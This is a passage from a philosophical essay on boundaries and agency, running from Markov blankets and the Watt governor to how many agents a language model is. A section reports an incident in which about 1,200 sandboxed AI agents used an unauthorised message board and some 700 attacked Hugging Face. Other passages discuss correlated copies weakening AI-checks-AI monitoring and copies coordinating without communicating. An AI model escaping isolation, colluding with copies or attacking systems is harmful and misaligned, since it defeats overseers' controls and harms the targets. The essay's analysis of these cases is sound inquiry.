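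The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch has pointed to a further difficulty. A set exists for itself only if no larger set that contains it has a higher Φ, so a change elsewhere in the larger set could end the smaller one's existence even if nothing inside it changed. That is odd in a theory that aims to say what exists independently of anything outside it. Defenders can answer that being a maximum is a comparative matter, but then a system does not fix its boundary entirely from the inside.

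The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that a large enough grid of very simple logic gates would have a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted the conclusion and counted such a grid as conscious. Another problem is that two overlapping candidates in a symmetrical system can have exactly the same Φ, so the rule needs a tie-breaker.

In practice, nobody can carry out the comparison for anything the size of a brain. Even twenty elements form 1,048,575 candidate sets, and there are 524,287 ways to cut the largest set in two. Researchers therefore decide in advance which elements and time steps to include, although the theory requires them to compare every alternative.

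## From being one thing to being an agent

A rule that picks out exactly one boundary around a brain or a cell doesn't tell us whether the thing inside does anything of its own accord. An *agent* has a boundary, but it also originates its own actions and steers outcomes towards a goal. Some supporters of the free energy principle think that having the right kind of boundary already makes a system an agent to some degree. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, write that we can think of any system with a Markov blanket as a rudimentary "agent" that is optimising the evidence for its own existence.

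This claim is weaker than it sounds. Statisticians call the probability that a model gives to some data the *evidence* for the model. If the data are the states of a system's blanket and the model is the system's steady state, high evidence only means that the blanket is in one of its usual states. Any system in a steady state spends most of its time in such states, by definition. Friston was more guarded in 2013, when he wrote that things with blankets will "appear" to model their world and act on it.

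Kirchhoff and colleagues see that their description covers too much, and give the example of two pendulums hanging from a beam that can move a little. Each pendulum tugs on the other through the beam until the two swing in step. If the beam is the blanket, someone who knows the state of one pendulum can work out a good deal about the other, so we could say that each infers the other. *Active inference* means reducing free energy both by adjusting internal states to fit what a system senses and by acting so that what it senses fits its internal states. Kirchhoff and colleagues call the pendulums' version "mere" active inference and do not count the pendulums as autonomous.

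### The steam engine's governor

In a Watt governor, the steam engine turns an upright spindle with two heavy balls hanging from it on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing out and up, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. The engine then slows, the balls drop and the valve opens again. In the 1990s, the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that a system can control something well without representing or computing anything.

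Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, chose the governor for this reason and showed that active inference can describe it anyway. Let ψ be the angle of the arms, ψ₀ the angle at which the engine and governor are in equilibrium, and ω the engine's speed. For small departures from equilibrium, ordinary mechanics gives

rate of change of ω = −(k/I) sin(ψ₀) (ψ − ψ₀)

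Here I is the flywheel's moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to speed up or slow down, and k measures how strongly the position of the arms affects the engine's torque. Baltieri and colleagues then derived the same equation from free energy:

1. They gave the governor a model of the engine, in which the angle it observes is a hidden state plus noise, and the hidden state returns to ψ₀ at a rate α.
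2. They wrote down the free energy for this model. It grows when the observed angle differs from the governor's estimate, and when the estimate moves in a way that the model doesn't predict.
3. They let both the estimate and the governor's action change in whichever direction reduces the free energy.
4. They made α very large, so that the estimate settles at ψ₀ almost immediately.
5. They set the governor's confidence in its observations to k/I, and the effect of its action on the angle to sin(ψ₀).

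The governor's action then changes at the same rate as the engine's speed, −(k/I) sin(ψ₀) (ψ − ψ₀). We can now describe the governor as an agent that expects to find its arms at ψ₀ and acts until they are there.

The details make this description look less impressive. Step 4 removes almost everything normally called inference, because the estimate stays at ψ₀ whatever the governor observes. Step 5 makes the governor's confidence depend on the flywheel, so doubling the flywheel's inertia would halve that confidence, even though the arms would be just as easy to observe. The governor also doesn't contain the target, because the equilibrium angle depends on the engine's load. By the same equations, a 21% heavier load makes the engine settle at a speed about 9% lower. So if the governor has a goal, that goal changes with the load.

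Baltieri and colleagues don't think they have shown that the governor has a mind. They say it would be a category mistake to look for the model inside it, because the noise terms and the large value of α express an observer's uncertainty and assumptions. Similarly, physicists can calculate the force between two electrons without supposing that either electron calculates its distance from the other. They also remark that one could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. The description therefore doesn't establish which of the two is in control.

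One reply is that the governor *is* a model of its environment for an outside observer, while a brain *has* a model and uses it. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) makes this distinction and proposes a test. We have good reason to say that a system has a model if saying so leads to new predictions that we can check. The test seems right, but the governor and the brain may both have blankets, so we have to distinguish them by experiments on what happens inside them rather than by their blankets.

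### Planning, strangeness and self-knowledge

Kirchhoff and colleagues add the requirement of *adaptive* active inference, in which a system compares the free energy it can expect after different actions. This requires a model of the actions' future consequences. For example, an animal that cannot swim can avoid a riverbank without first falling in. A pendulum responds only to the beam's current motion. If pendulums could jump between beams, and chose those whose slight movements revealed another pendulum further along, Kirchhoff and colleagues would regard their behaviour as adaptive.

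Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, try to state the extra structure in terms of which states influence which. They sort particles, Friston's word for anything with a blanket, by three conditions:

| Kind of particle | Condition |
|---|---|
| Active | It has active states |
| Conservative | It is active, and random noise in its own states is negligible |
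| Strange | It is conservative, and its active states don't directly influence its internal states |

Being active is easy, since even a pebble that warms the river at night has states that influence the outside. Being conservative isn't much harder, because noise averages out in large objects, and Friston and colleagues say one could argue that everything on a large scale qualifies. They show that the most likely behaviour of a conservative particle has a low *expected free energy*:

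expected free energy = expected surprise of sensations − expected information gain

The information gain is how much the particle's sensations would reduce uncertainty about the outside. A particle that keeps its expected free energy low will look as if it is both seeking its usual sensations and exploring. In one simulation, an artificial eye looked at a picture of a face that might be upright, inverted or rotated. It made eight movements, each to the spot it expected would reduce its uncertainty the most. But the researchers programmed it to choose movements by their expected free energy, so the simulation shows how such an agent would behave but doesn't show that the three conditions produce one.

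The strangeness condition is meant to capture something closer to agency. If a particle's actions affect its internal states only through its senses, the internal states must infer those actions along with everything else outside. Friston and colleagues say that such particles look as if they have agency, and give the example of a fish. An observer sees the fish hunting for food, but from the perspective of its internal states, the water carries it along in a way that brings food to its mouth.

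An old-fashioned thermostat seems to satisfy this condition too. It contains a metal strip that curls as the air cools and closes a switch. The curl of the strip is the internal state, the temperature of the air around it is the sensory state, and the current to the heater is the active state. The current affects the strip only by warming the room, and the strip follows the temperature closely enough to carry the information that Friston and colleagues require. Some thermostats also have a small resistor through which the current warms the strip directly while the heater is on, so that the heater switches off early and the room doesn't overheat. The resistor makes the thermostat better at controlling the room but, by the definition, turns it from a strange particle into an ordinary one, so strangeness doesn't seem to measure agency.

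The fish doesn't know that it is doing anything, and Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, ask what would have to change for it to know. They propose a particle with another particle inside it. The outer part has beliefs about the world, in the technical sense that its states encode probabilities, and the inner part has beliefs about those beliefs. In the active version, the inner part can also alter the outer part's beliefs, which Sandved-Smith and Da Costa compare to directing one's attention. The inner part can then represent how the outer part's beliefs and actions are related, which they call a *sense* of agency.

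Sandved-Smith and Da Costa measure the strength of the sense of agency by the mutual information between beliefs and actions, as the inner part represents them. Suppose the inner part gives equal probability to two outer beliefs, "food on the left" and "food on the right". If it represents each belief as paired with a movement to that side, the strength is one bit. If it represents the movements as unrelated to the beliefs, the strength is zero. However, mutual information is the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish beliefs that cause movements from movements that cause beliefs, and only the first should feel like agency. They suggest testing the measure on people who have to work out which of several squares on a screen they control. They leave the exact conditions under which a physical system has beliefs of this kind to later work.

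A sense of agency is also different from agency. For agency, Sandved-Smith and Da Costa require only that a particle's active states depend on its internal states, as a thermostat's do.

### Four choices and a thermostat

Perhaps the search for the missing ingredient fails because agency isn't a property a system has on its own. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can say whether something is an agent only relative to a *frame*, a set of choices somebody makes beforehand. They take four conditions for agency, largely from earlier work by Xabier Barandiaran and others, and argue that each depends on such a choice.

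An agent must be an individual, so someone has to choose its boundary. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. We might count the stick as part of her or as part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing with it.

An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A wall that collapses when a wrecking ball hits it is not the source of its fall, since the energy came from the ball. A bird seems to be the source of its flapping, but its energy came from the seeds it ate, so whether it counts as the source depends on how far back we trace the causes and which variables we include.

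The third condition is a goal, but goals are too easy to attribute. We could say that a rock wants to roll downhill, or that a thermostat stuck at 20 degrees wants to be set there. Computer scientists who infer a system's goals from its behaviour face an extreme version of this problem. A goal of complete indifference fits any behaviour, because if every outcome is equally good, no action is a mistake. To exclude it, researchers have to add a principle of their own, such as a preference for simple explanations.

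Finally, an agent must adapt what it does. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever it rains adapts to the weather, but she also follows a rule that never changes. Whether we call her adaptive depends on which changes we decide to count.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency depends on all four choices. The table shows how this could work for a thermostat that someone has set to 20 degrees.

| Choice | A lenient frame | A strict frame |
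|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Around the thermostat and heater | Around the thermostat and heater |
| Variables | Room temperature, switch, heater | The same, plus the person who sets the dial |
| Standard for goals | Aiming at 20 degrees predicts what the switch does | The system can change its own goal |
| Standard for adaptation | What the system does corrects the temperature | The system changes its rule if the correction stops working |
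| Is it an agent? | Yes | No |

Two people who adopt these frames can agree about everything that happens in the room. Changing only the standard for adaptation would change whether the thermostat counts as an agent. Moving the boundary also matters, because the thermostat and the person who sets it are together an agent even by the strict standards.

However, the argument doesn't establish that whether a system is an agent changes from one frame to another. It shows only that we need a frame to ask the question, since we have to say which system we mean and what would count as agency. Abel and colleagues say that nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries, and that the verdict on goals is open for nearly all systems and the verdict on adaptation for many. For the source of action, they claim only that two plausible sets of variables give different verdicts in some cases. Even if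 the verdict on each condition varies between frames, the verdict on agency may not. For example, a system that adapts only in frames where it has no goal isn't an agent in any frame. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition of a frame and no proof, and they describe their argument as purely philosophical.

### If actions had different effects

For the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on a test that Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed in *Discovering Agents* (2023). Under this test, an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. The change must be in the system's *policy*, the rule that connects what it does with what it observes.

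Suppose the room is at 18 degrees, and someone secretly replaces the heater with a cooler. The thermostat switches the cooler on and leaves it on indefinitely as the room gets colder. It would have switched a heater off once the room was warm, so its behaviour has changed. But its rule is still "on below 20 degrees, off above", so it fails the test. A person who turned a dial to warm a room and found it getting colder would soon turn the dial the other way.

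This result depends on what the model includes. Suppose we add the engineer who wired the thermostat, and make the replacement before she starts work. If she knew that the device would cool the room, she would wire the switch the other way round. The thermostat's rule now depends on the effects of its actions, so the model contains an agent, which we can sensibly take to be the engineer. But if we left her out and still let the rule vary with the kind of device, the thermostat would seem to be the agent.

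Whether a system passes the test can also depend on the period the model covers. A thermostat that reversed its rule after an hour of failure would pass in a model of a whole day but not in a model of ten minutes. Kenton and colleagues accept this kind of dependence. They say, in a sentence that Abel and colleagues quote, that discovering an agent is "relative to a frame", meaning a choice of variables.

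Still, once we have fixed the variables and the period, anyone can replace the heater and see what happens. This can tell us more than watching, because the thermostat and the person might behave identically for years if nobody replaced the heater. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A quantifiable information-processing hierarchy provides a necessary condition for detecting agency*, make a similar point about poker. The best player at the table can lose through bad luck, so to judge her ability we have to ask what she would have done with other cards.

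### Goals and beliefs that help to predict

Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power might also help us choose a frame, an idea they connect with Dennett. In *The Intentional Stance*, he distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we calculate from its materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer intended. From the intentional stance, we assume that it has beliefs and desires and will do what makes sense given them. We treat chess programs this way because someone who assumes only that a program wants to win can often predict its reply to a check, while someone reading its code might take days to do the same. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and well.

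The intentional stance gives little help with a thermostat. "It wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that it is at 18" predicts that the heater will come on, but so does "on below 20 degrees", which is shorter. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the description that mentions a desire gives the wrong prediction. A system that wanted a warm room and noticed it getting colder would switch the cooler off, but the thermostat keeps it running. Kenton's causal test and Dennett's stance therefore lead to the same conclusion here, because attributing a goal to a system is most useful for prediction when the system adapts its methods to new conditions, which is also when it passes the test. The Watt governor does badly by both standards, because if someone reversed the linkage to its valve, it would drive the engine faster and faster.

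Ladyman and Ross's ban on redundant patterns applies here. If a simple rule supports every prediction that talk of a thermostat's goal supports, and does so more efficiently, we have no reason to count the goal as a real pattern. We might still find it convenient to speak of the thermostat's wishes, for example if we knew its setting but not how it worked.

Another question is whether a system's supposed beliefs are consistent. Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and Simon McGregor made this precise in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021). An interpretation, in their sense, assigns a set of probabilities about hidden facts to each internal state of a system, along with a model of how those facts produce what the system observes. It is consistent if the probabilities always change as Bayes' rule requires when an observation moves the system from one state to another.

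For example, suppose a hidden lamp is one of two kinds. Kind A flashes red two-thirds of the time and green one-third, and kind B does the reverse. A counter starts at 0, goes up by one after each red flash and down by one after each green flash. We can interpret a reading of n as odds of 2ⁿ to 1 that the lamp is of kind A, so a reading of 3 means 8 to 1. A red flash is twice as likely from A as from B, so it should double the odds, and adding one to n does that. A green flash should halve them, and subtracting one does that. The interpretation is therefore consistent, at least until the counter reaches the largest or smallest number it can hold.

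A switch that records only the colour of the last flash fails this test. It is in the same state after two red flashes as after one, although the second flash should have doubled the odds. With this model, the interpretation is consistent only if it treats the switch as already certain about the lamp, in which case no flash changes its belief. The estimate in the description of the governor has the same defect, because it stays at the target whatever the angle of the arms.

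Consistency therefore rules out some interpretations, but too many remain. The counter also fits lamps that flash one colour three-quarters of the time, if we read a count of n as odds of 3ⁿ to 1, so its workings do not determine its beliefs. We can even interpret every state of a rock as the belief that a coin in a distant city is equally likely to have landed heads or tails. Nothing that happens to the rock carries information about the coin, so Bayes' rule requires the odds to stay the same, and they do. Every system thus has some consistent interpretation, much as arithmetic could create a Markov blanket in three channels of unrelated static.

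The counter also takes no actions, so at best it is a reasoner and not an agent. Biehl and Virgo later added goals, requiring a system's actions to be the best ones given its interpreted beliefs. The goal of complete indifference is a problem here too, because it makes every action equally good. As with the choice of variables for a blanket, we can work out mathematically what follows from an interpretation, but we need some other reason, such as better predictions, to adopt it.

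### Whether frames make agency subjective

Kagan and colleagues object that frame-dependence makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", and so not an objective feature of anything. This doesn't follow. Table salt dissolves in water but not in olive oil, so whether it dissolves depends on the liquid, but not on anyone's perspective. Similarly, the thermostat meets the lenient standards in the table and fails the strict ones, and this is true whichever standards someone prefers.

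The objection has more force against Abel and colleagues' description of frames as arbitrary. They take the term from physics, where a rule converts velocities from one frame to another, but no rule converts the verdict on one set of standards into the verdict on another. So the choice of frame matters more here than it does for velocity, and we need reasons for it.

Kagan and colleagues hope to avoid the choice by looking at how a system processes information. They describe three classes:

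| Class | What the system does with its input |
|---|---|
| I | Passes it on in a form from which one could recover it, apart from noise |
| II | Transforms it irreversibly, by a fixed rule |
| III | Transforms it irreversibly, by a rule that changes with the system's own past activity |

They propose that only systems in Class III can be agents, though not all of them need be. The requirement is sensible, and a thermostat fails it. But they put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although "bang-bang" is engineers' term for control that switches something fully on or fully off. Both classifications are defensible, depending on what counts as the input. If the input is the temperature in degrees, nobody can recover it from knowing that the heater is on, which puts the thermostat in Class II. If the input is only "too cold" or "warm enough", anyone can recover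 it, so the thermostat belongs in Class I.

The line between Class II and Class III also depends on which variables we choose. A thermostat that learns when people are at home changes its rule for when to switch on the heater. But if we treat what it has learned as another variable, as we did with the coat that changes how fast a person loses heat, the rule is fixed. The three classes are therefore relative to a frame.

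A description that depends on a choice of frame can still be useful, because some frames are better than others. A standard for adaptation doesn't help us tell agents from other things if everything passes it or nothing does. If any change in a system's output counts as adaptation, a stone that warms up in the sun is adaptive. If nothing with a fixed underlying rule can be adaptive, then perhaps nothing is, since we can redescribe a changing rule as a fixed rule with more variables. We can also reject a boundary if experiments show that nothing changes there, and a goal if assuming it predicts the system's behaviour no better than a simple rule does.

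### Verdicts that hold on every reasonable frame

We can treat agency the way Lewis treated the edge of a cloud. "This system is an agent" is then true without qualification if it holds under every frame that survives objections like these, and false if it holds under none of them.

A crow fetching food is clearly an agent. If someone blocks its route, it takes another, and if a trick for opening a box stops working, it tries something else. When it has eaten enough, it does other things, such as building a nest. People may disagree about whether a stick it uses is part of it, but this affects where the agent ends, not whether there is one. A rock rolling downhill is clearly not an agent, because a ridge in its path stops it and it never finds a way round.

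A marble in a bowl is a slightly harder case because it returns to the bottom after someone pushes it, which we could describe as correcting for a disturbance. But the energy for its return comes from the push, so the marble is not the source of its movement, just as the wall is not the source of its collapse. Any frame that excludes the wall for this reason should also exclude the marble.

The thermostat and the governor fall in between. They draw on a supply of power to correct for disturbances, but they keep applying the same rule even when it makes matters worse. Some reasonable purposes call for a lenient frame. An engineer designing a heating system may usefully treat the thermostat as one of several controllers that pursue different targets. If she wants to know who is to blame for a cold building, she needs a frame that includes the person who set the dial. There is no further fact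 for her to discover about whether the thermostat is *really* an agent.

Some comparisons between systems hold under different standards, even when the verdict on whether a system is an agent changes. The crow passes both the lenient and the strict standards for adaptation, the thermostat passes only the lenient one, and the rock passes neither. So on these standards, anyone who counts the thermostat as an agent must also count the crow, and need not count the rock. However, whether a moth is more of an agent than a thermostat that learns depends on whether a frame gives more weight to being the source of one's actions or to adapting them. The moth finds its own food and nobody sets its goals, but it may keep flying at a lamp however badly this turns out. The learning thermostat can change its rule when the rule stops working, but people supply its power and choose its target.

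## What counts as one agent in artificial systems

One line of reasoning leads from theories of boundaries to claims about artificial systems:

1. An agent must be one thing.
2. A theory of boundaries identifies what the one thing is.
3. So a theory of boundaries can support claims about agency in AI.

Showing that a system is one thing gives only limited support for calling it one agent, since a pebble is also one thing but isn't an agent. A theory of boundaries can't give even that support if it identifies no single thing in an artificial system, or identifies several and gives no reason to choose between them.

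How serious this is depends on how people want to use the claim. An engineer may want to predict what a system will do, a court may want to know who is responsible for some harm, and someone concerned with welfare may want to count *subjects of interests*, beings for whom things can go well or badly. These uses can call for different units even in familiar cases. Treating each team as a unit helps to predict a football match, but the referee sends off individual players, and a fire service evacuating the stadium would count individual people.

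### Where a learning program ends

A *reinforcement learner* is a program that observes the state of its environment, acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy to collect more. Researchers who train such programs on old video games usually shrink the screen image before a neural network processes it. Nan Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that we can count the shrinking as part of either the agent or the environment. The same goes for the network's early layers and for the random-number generator inside the game.

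In Jiang's smallest example, a program meets situations A and B equally often and has only one action, which earns a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The program can't tell A from B, so it always estimates a reward of 0.5. If the step that merges A and B belongs to the agent, the true values are 1 and 0, and both estimates are wrong. If that step belongs to the environment, there is only one situation, its average reward is 0.5, and the estimate is correct. A standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 when the step belongs to the environment, but only −0.5 when it belongs to the agent, although the program never earns less than 0.

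Counting the random-number generator as part of an agent's input can change which policy is best. A computer calculates its random numbers from a number in its memory, so if we count the whole memory as the agent's input, nothing in the game is left to chance. In a simplified version of another of Jiang's examples, a player picks one of two coins and then bets on heads or tails. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads nine times out of ten. A player who sees only the screen should pick the biased coin and bet on heads, which wins 90% of the time. If the player also receives the generator's number, they know how either coin will land and can win every time with either. Their best policy might then use only the fair coin, and a learner who copied it without seeing the number would win only half the time.

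Other quantities stay the same wherever the boundary goes. A given policy earns the same reward on average from the start of the game, and many learning algorithms behave the same way. So the boundary matters little for predicting this program, but a lot for judging whether it did as well as it could have, because that depends on what we count as available to it. When a player bets on heads and the biased coin lands tails, the bet was not a mistake if the generator was hidden, but it was an obvious one if the generator's number counts as something the player received.

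Abel and colleagues use Jiang's results to support their claim that agency depends on a frame. Jiang also shows how to avoid some of this dependence by restating the theorem using only the network's outputs, averaged over the data. The new guarantee is 0.5 with either boundary.

### Six candidates in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Training sets billions of numbers, called *weights*, which then normally stay fixed. To answer a user, a computer loads the weights, processes the conversation so far and produces a reply piece by piece. A company runs many copies at once, so successive replies in one conversation may come from different machines. This leaves at least six candidates for "the agent":

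- the weights
- one running instance, meaning a copy of the weights at work on particular hardware
- one conversation, whichever machines produce the replies
- a persona, such as Anthropic's assistant Claude, which appears in many conversations
- a model with tools and memory, which can run programs and keep notes
- a group of agents that exchange messages

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, warns that the conversation may seem the obvious choice partly because of design, as chat windows look like the apps people use to message their friends. Jan Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* (2025) also lists the model family, which keeps a name and a similar character through many updates, and a loose collective of all current AI systems. A commenter on *The Pando Problem* thinks that a program built from several models that leave notes for each other is most like an organisation.

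The table applies the three main accounts of boundaries to the six candidates. The verdicts are the author's analysis, not results from the literature.

| Candidate | Does it have a Markov blanket? | Does treating it as a unit improve predictions? | Do its processes sustain one another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No, because they don't vary while the model runs | Yes, for how any copy will respond to a given input | No |
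| One running instance | Yes, made up of its inputs and outputs | Yes, but often for only one reply | No |
| One conversation | Yes, over its whole history | Yes, for what comes next in that conversation | No |
| Persona | Only as a scattered set of instances | Yes, if its traits carry over to new tasks | No |
| Model with tools and memory | Yes, if we list every channel | Yes, for behaviour across many conversations | Hardly, since people run the hardware |
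| Communicating group | Yes, and so does each member | Yes, if the messages affect what members do | Hardly, for the same reason |

The blanket column excludes very little, since even two unrelated conversations, taken together, have a blanket. The column on closure, the mutual dependence of processes, excludes nearly everything. Either there are no individuals here or an individual can exist without closure. Only prediction favours some candidates over others, and which one it favours depends on what we want to predict. (Integrated information theory compares sets of physical elements, so it could choose among pieces of hardware but not among conversations that move between machines.)

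Definitions of an agent can also narrow the list. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, sets three minimum conditions: the system must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals in several steps, and keep track of the environment's state between interactions. A file of weights meets none of these conditions, and Bent says that basic chatbots fail the first. A model with tools and memory can meet all three. The chatbot and the model with tools may use the same weights, so whether we find an agent depends on how much of the surrounding system we include.

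### Copies that behave alike

Two running instances with the same weights tend to act alike even when they can't communicate, because the weights are a *common cause* of what both do. Suppose an observer knows that a company uses one of two models but not which. Model A answers "yes" to a certain question 90% of the time, and model B 10% of the time. If the two models are equally likely, the chance of a "yes" from any one instance is 50%. But if one instance has already answered "yes", the chance that the other will do so too is

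0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If the observer knows that the company uses model A, the chance is 0.9 whatever the other instance said. In general, let w stand for the weights, x₁ and x₂ for the inputs that reach the two instances from outside the pair, and y₁ and y₂ for their outputs. If nothing else connects the instances, then

p(y₁, y₂ | w, x₁, x₂) = p(y₁ | w, x₁) p(y₂ | w, x₂)

so the instances are independent once we know the weights and inputs.

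This stops being true if anything else connects them. Suppose the second instance reads the first one's answer and repeats it half the time. Under model A, the chance that it answers "yes" is then 0.95 after a "yes" and 0.45 after a "no", even though the observer knows the weights and inputs. A shared random-number generator would have a similar effect without any message, because language models usually use random numbers to choose their words. Correlation that remains once the weights and inputs are known is therefore evidence of a further connection, but not necessarily of communication.

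Two instances whose behaviour is correlated because of a common cause are still two things, just as identical twins are, but the correlation can matter a great deal for prediction. Suppose a company uses one instance to check another's work, and each misses 10% of errors. If they miss errors independently, only 1% get past both, but if they always miss the same ones, 10% do. Someone who wrongly assumes the two are independent will badly overestimate the protection.

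Some writers would still count the copies as one agent. In a post labelled "wildly speculative", Beren (2026) defines an agent as a policy and argues that two agents with the same policy but different histories are effectively the same agent. Beren doesn't claim that this is necessarily the best view of individuality. The definition is useful for predicting how a model will respond to a new situation. It is less useful to a court that needs to distinguish a copy that has given dangerous advice from one that has not, because the difference lies in their histories.

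Kulveit is more interested in how copies might coordinate without communicating. He suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. They can't easily have a real fight, because whatever controls the right hand knows too much about what the left will do. Similarly, a system that expects others like it to act in a certain way may take this as evidence about what it will do itself, and act accordingly. Many plans for AI safety set AI systems against each other as if they were separate players in a game, and Kulveit warns that the outcome depends on how we identify the players. He is arguing about what could happen, not reporting an experiment. The formula above doesn't rule out such coordination, because two copies can be independent given their weights and still choose the same action nearly every time.

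### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

The question of one agent or many arose in July 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, over several days. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the incident with two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were running in separate *sandboxes*, environments meant to isolate a program.

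The agents nevertheless communicated through an unauthorised message board. *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish-language page on the investigation, reports a total of more than 70,000 messages and files and says that 700 of the agents later took part in the attack. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, so their account of what the agents were doing may be incomplete.

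The designers had in effect tried to give each agent a boundary. If the sandboxes had worked, the agents would have been like the two instances without a connection, independent given their weights and inputs, but the message board connected them. We can still draw a blanket around each agent if we include the messages it read and posted, and another around the whole group if we include everything that passed between the board and the outside world. Statistically, we can therefore count 1,200 agents, one agent, or many numbers in between.

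For prediction, what counts as one agent depends on the question. Someone explaining how an attack could continue for days has to consider the group, because the agents drew on each other's work. But we can infer little about any particular member from what the group did. If 700 of 1,200 agents took part and we know nothing else, recording which ones did takes about 0.98 bits per agent, close to the 1 bit per toss needed to record the results of a fair coin. One agent described another's conduct as malicious and decided not to take part, according to a reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

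That refusal doesn't prove that there were many agents, since a person can also resist an impulse. An experiment in a safe simulation would provide better evidence. Researchers could remove some members of a group and see whether the others took over their work, or cut the connection and see whether the common project collapsed. A group that reorganised itself to reach the same goal would be acting like the crow when someone blocks its route.

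A system could pass such a test and its members could still be agents too. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, define *functional agency* as the ability to act towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They argue that a system can have a form of collective agency that arises from interactions among much simpler agents, people and the environment. A football team can change its tactics when a player is sent off, and each remaining player can adapt too, so we may not have to choose between counting one agent and counting many.

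The number of agents is also a poor guide to who is responsible. Treating the 1,200 as a single agent would mean blaming the one that refused along with those that attacked, while treating them as separate would leave out the board, without which the attack might not have happened. In either case, OpenAI ran the agents and was responsible for isolating them.

### What people talk to

Philosophers have mostly discussed the case of a single user talking to a chatbot. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers argues that the user is talking to a *quasi-agent* with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. These terms let him describe its behaviour without first settling whether it has a genuine mind. In his view, the quasi-agent is a virtual entity bound to a *thread*, which is the conversation together with the memory that links its parts. It is distinct from both the abstract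 model and any piece of hardware.

*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* supports this view with the example of an online shopping cart. Machines around the world keep track of what is in an Amazon customer's cart, but we still regard the cart as a real virtual object that lasts and that the customer can use reliably. The comparison answers the objection that nothing can persist if it moves between machines. It doesn't show that LLMs are agents, because a shopping cart persists without having any beliefs or goals. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of these systems and neglects *phenomenology*, the study of experience.

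Jonathan Birch takes the spread across machines more seriously. According to Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, he thinks that no continuous mind can be identified with a character, because several models may help to produce it in one conversation. He therefore regards the character as a projection by the user. Keeling and Street themselves defend the possibility that a character is a continuous entity with beliefs, desires and intentions. For those who think that functional unity is enough, the parts must work together in the right way but need not be in one machine. The two halves of a brain, for example, are different pieces of tissue that work together. But this comparison only helps if the machines in a conversation are connected closely enough, and often the main thing that passes from one to the next is the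 transcript.

Michele Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, starts from the fact that some users recognise a reply as typical of Claude without knowing which machine or model produced it. Loi compares this to recognising David Gilmour's style in an unfamiliar guitar solo. A style can be real and support predictions about new solos without being an individual. On this view, the same character can appear in different systems, and one system can change its character. Loi proposes testing whether people still recognise Claude's manner when researchers hide its name and remove its favourite phrases, but reports no results.

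Other researchers look for personas inside the network. Certain patterns of activity go with particular traits, such as flattery, and researchers can strengthen or weaken a trait by changing the pattern. Loi describes two ways Beckmann and Butlin (2026) use this work to pick out candidate minds. The first counts each stretch of a conversation with a single active persona as one candidate. The second counts all the stretches where one model has the same persona as one candidate, even across different conversations. Beckmann and Butlin regard the evidence for such well-defined personas as preliminary.

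The number of agents depends on what we count as one. Suppose one model holds three conversations, keeping persona A throughout two and switching from A to B halfway through the third.

| What we count | Number |
|---|---|
| Models | 1 |
| Conversations | 3 |
| Stretches of one persona within a conversation | 4 |
| Personas across all the model's conversations | 2 |

If the company moves one of the A conversations to a newer model halfway through, the number of stretches rises to five. This is because, on Beckmann and Butlin's account, a change of model ends the old candidate even if the user doesn't notice.

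For most predictions, people can switch between these counts as convenient. This is harder when counting subjects of interests, because the number affects how much is at stake. *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI* describes, without endorsing it, the view that each conversation thread has its own welfare subject. On that view, a user who opened ten new chats would create ten subjects, whereas if the subject were the model, the user would create none. If language models have no interests, there are no subjects, however many threads or personas there are. We can't use the accounts of boundaries to decide which of these is true, because each candidate can have a boundary whether or not it has interests.

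It may also be a mistake to expect any unit to be the self. Murray Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) asks what consciousness and selfhood could be like for such systems, and ends with something close to the Buddhist idea of emptiness. Kulveit compares these systems to Pando, a grove of aspens in Utah with about 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from one root system. If one trunk is felled, the others still stand, so each is in a sense an individual, but so is the whole grove. Two isolated copies of a model are like an aspen and a cutting planted miles away, which share their genes but not their roots, whereas the agents on the message board had something more like a shared root.

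### Whether an individual must keep itself going

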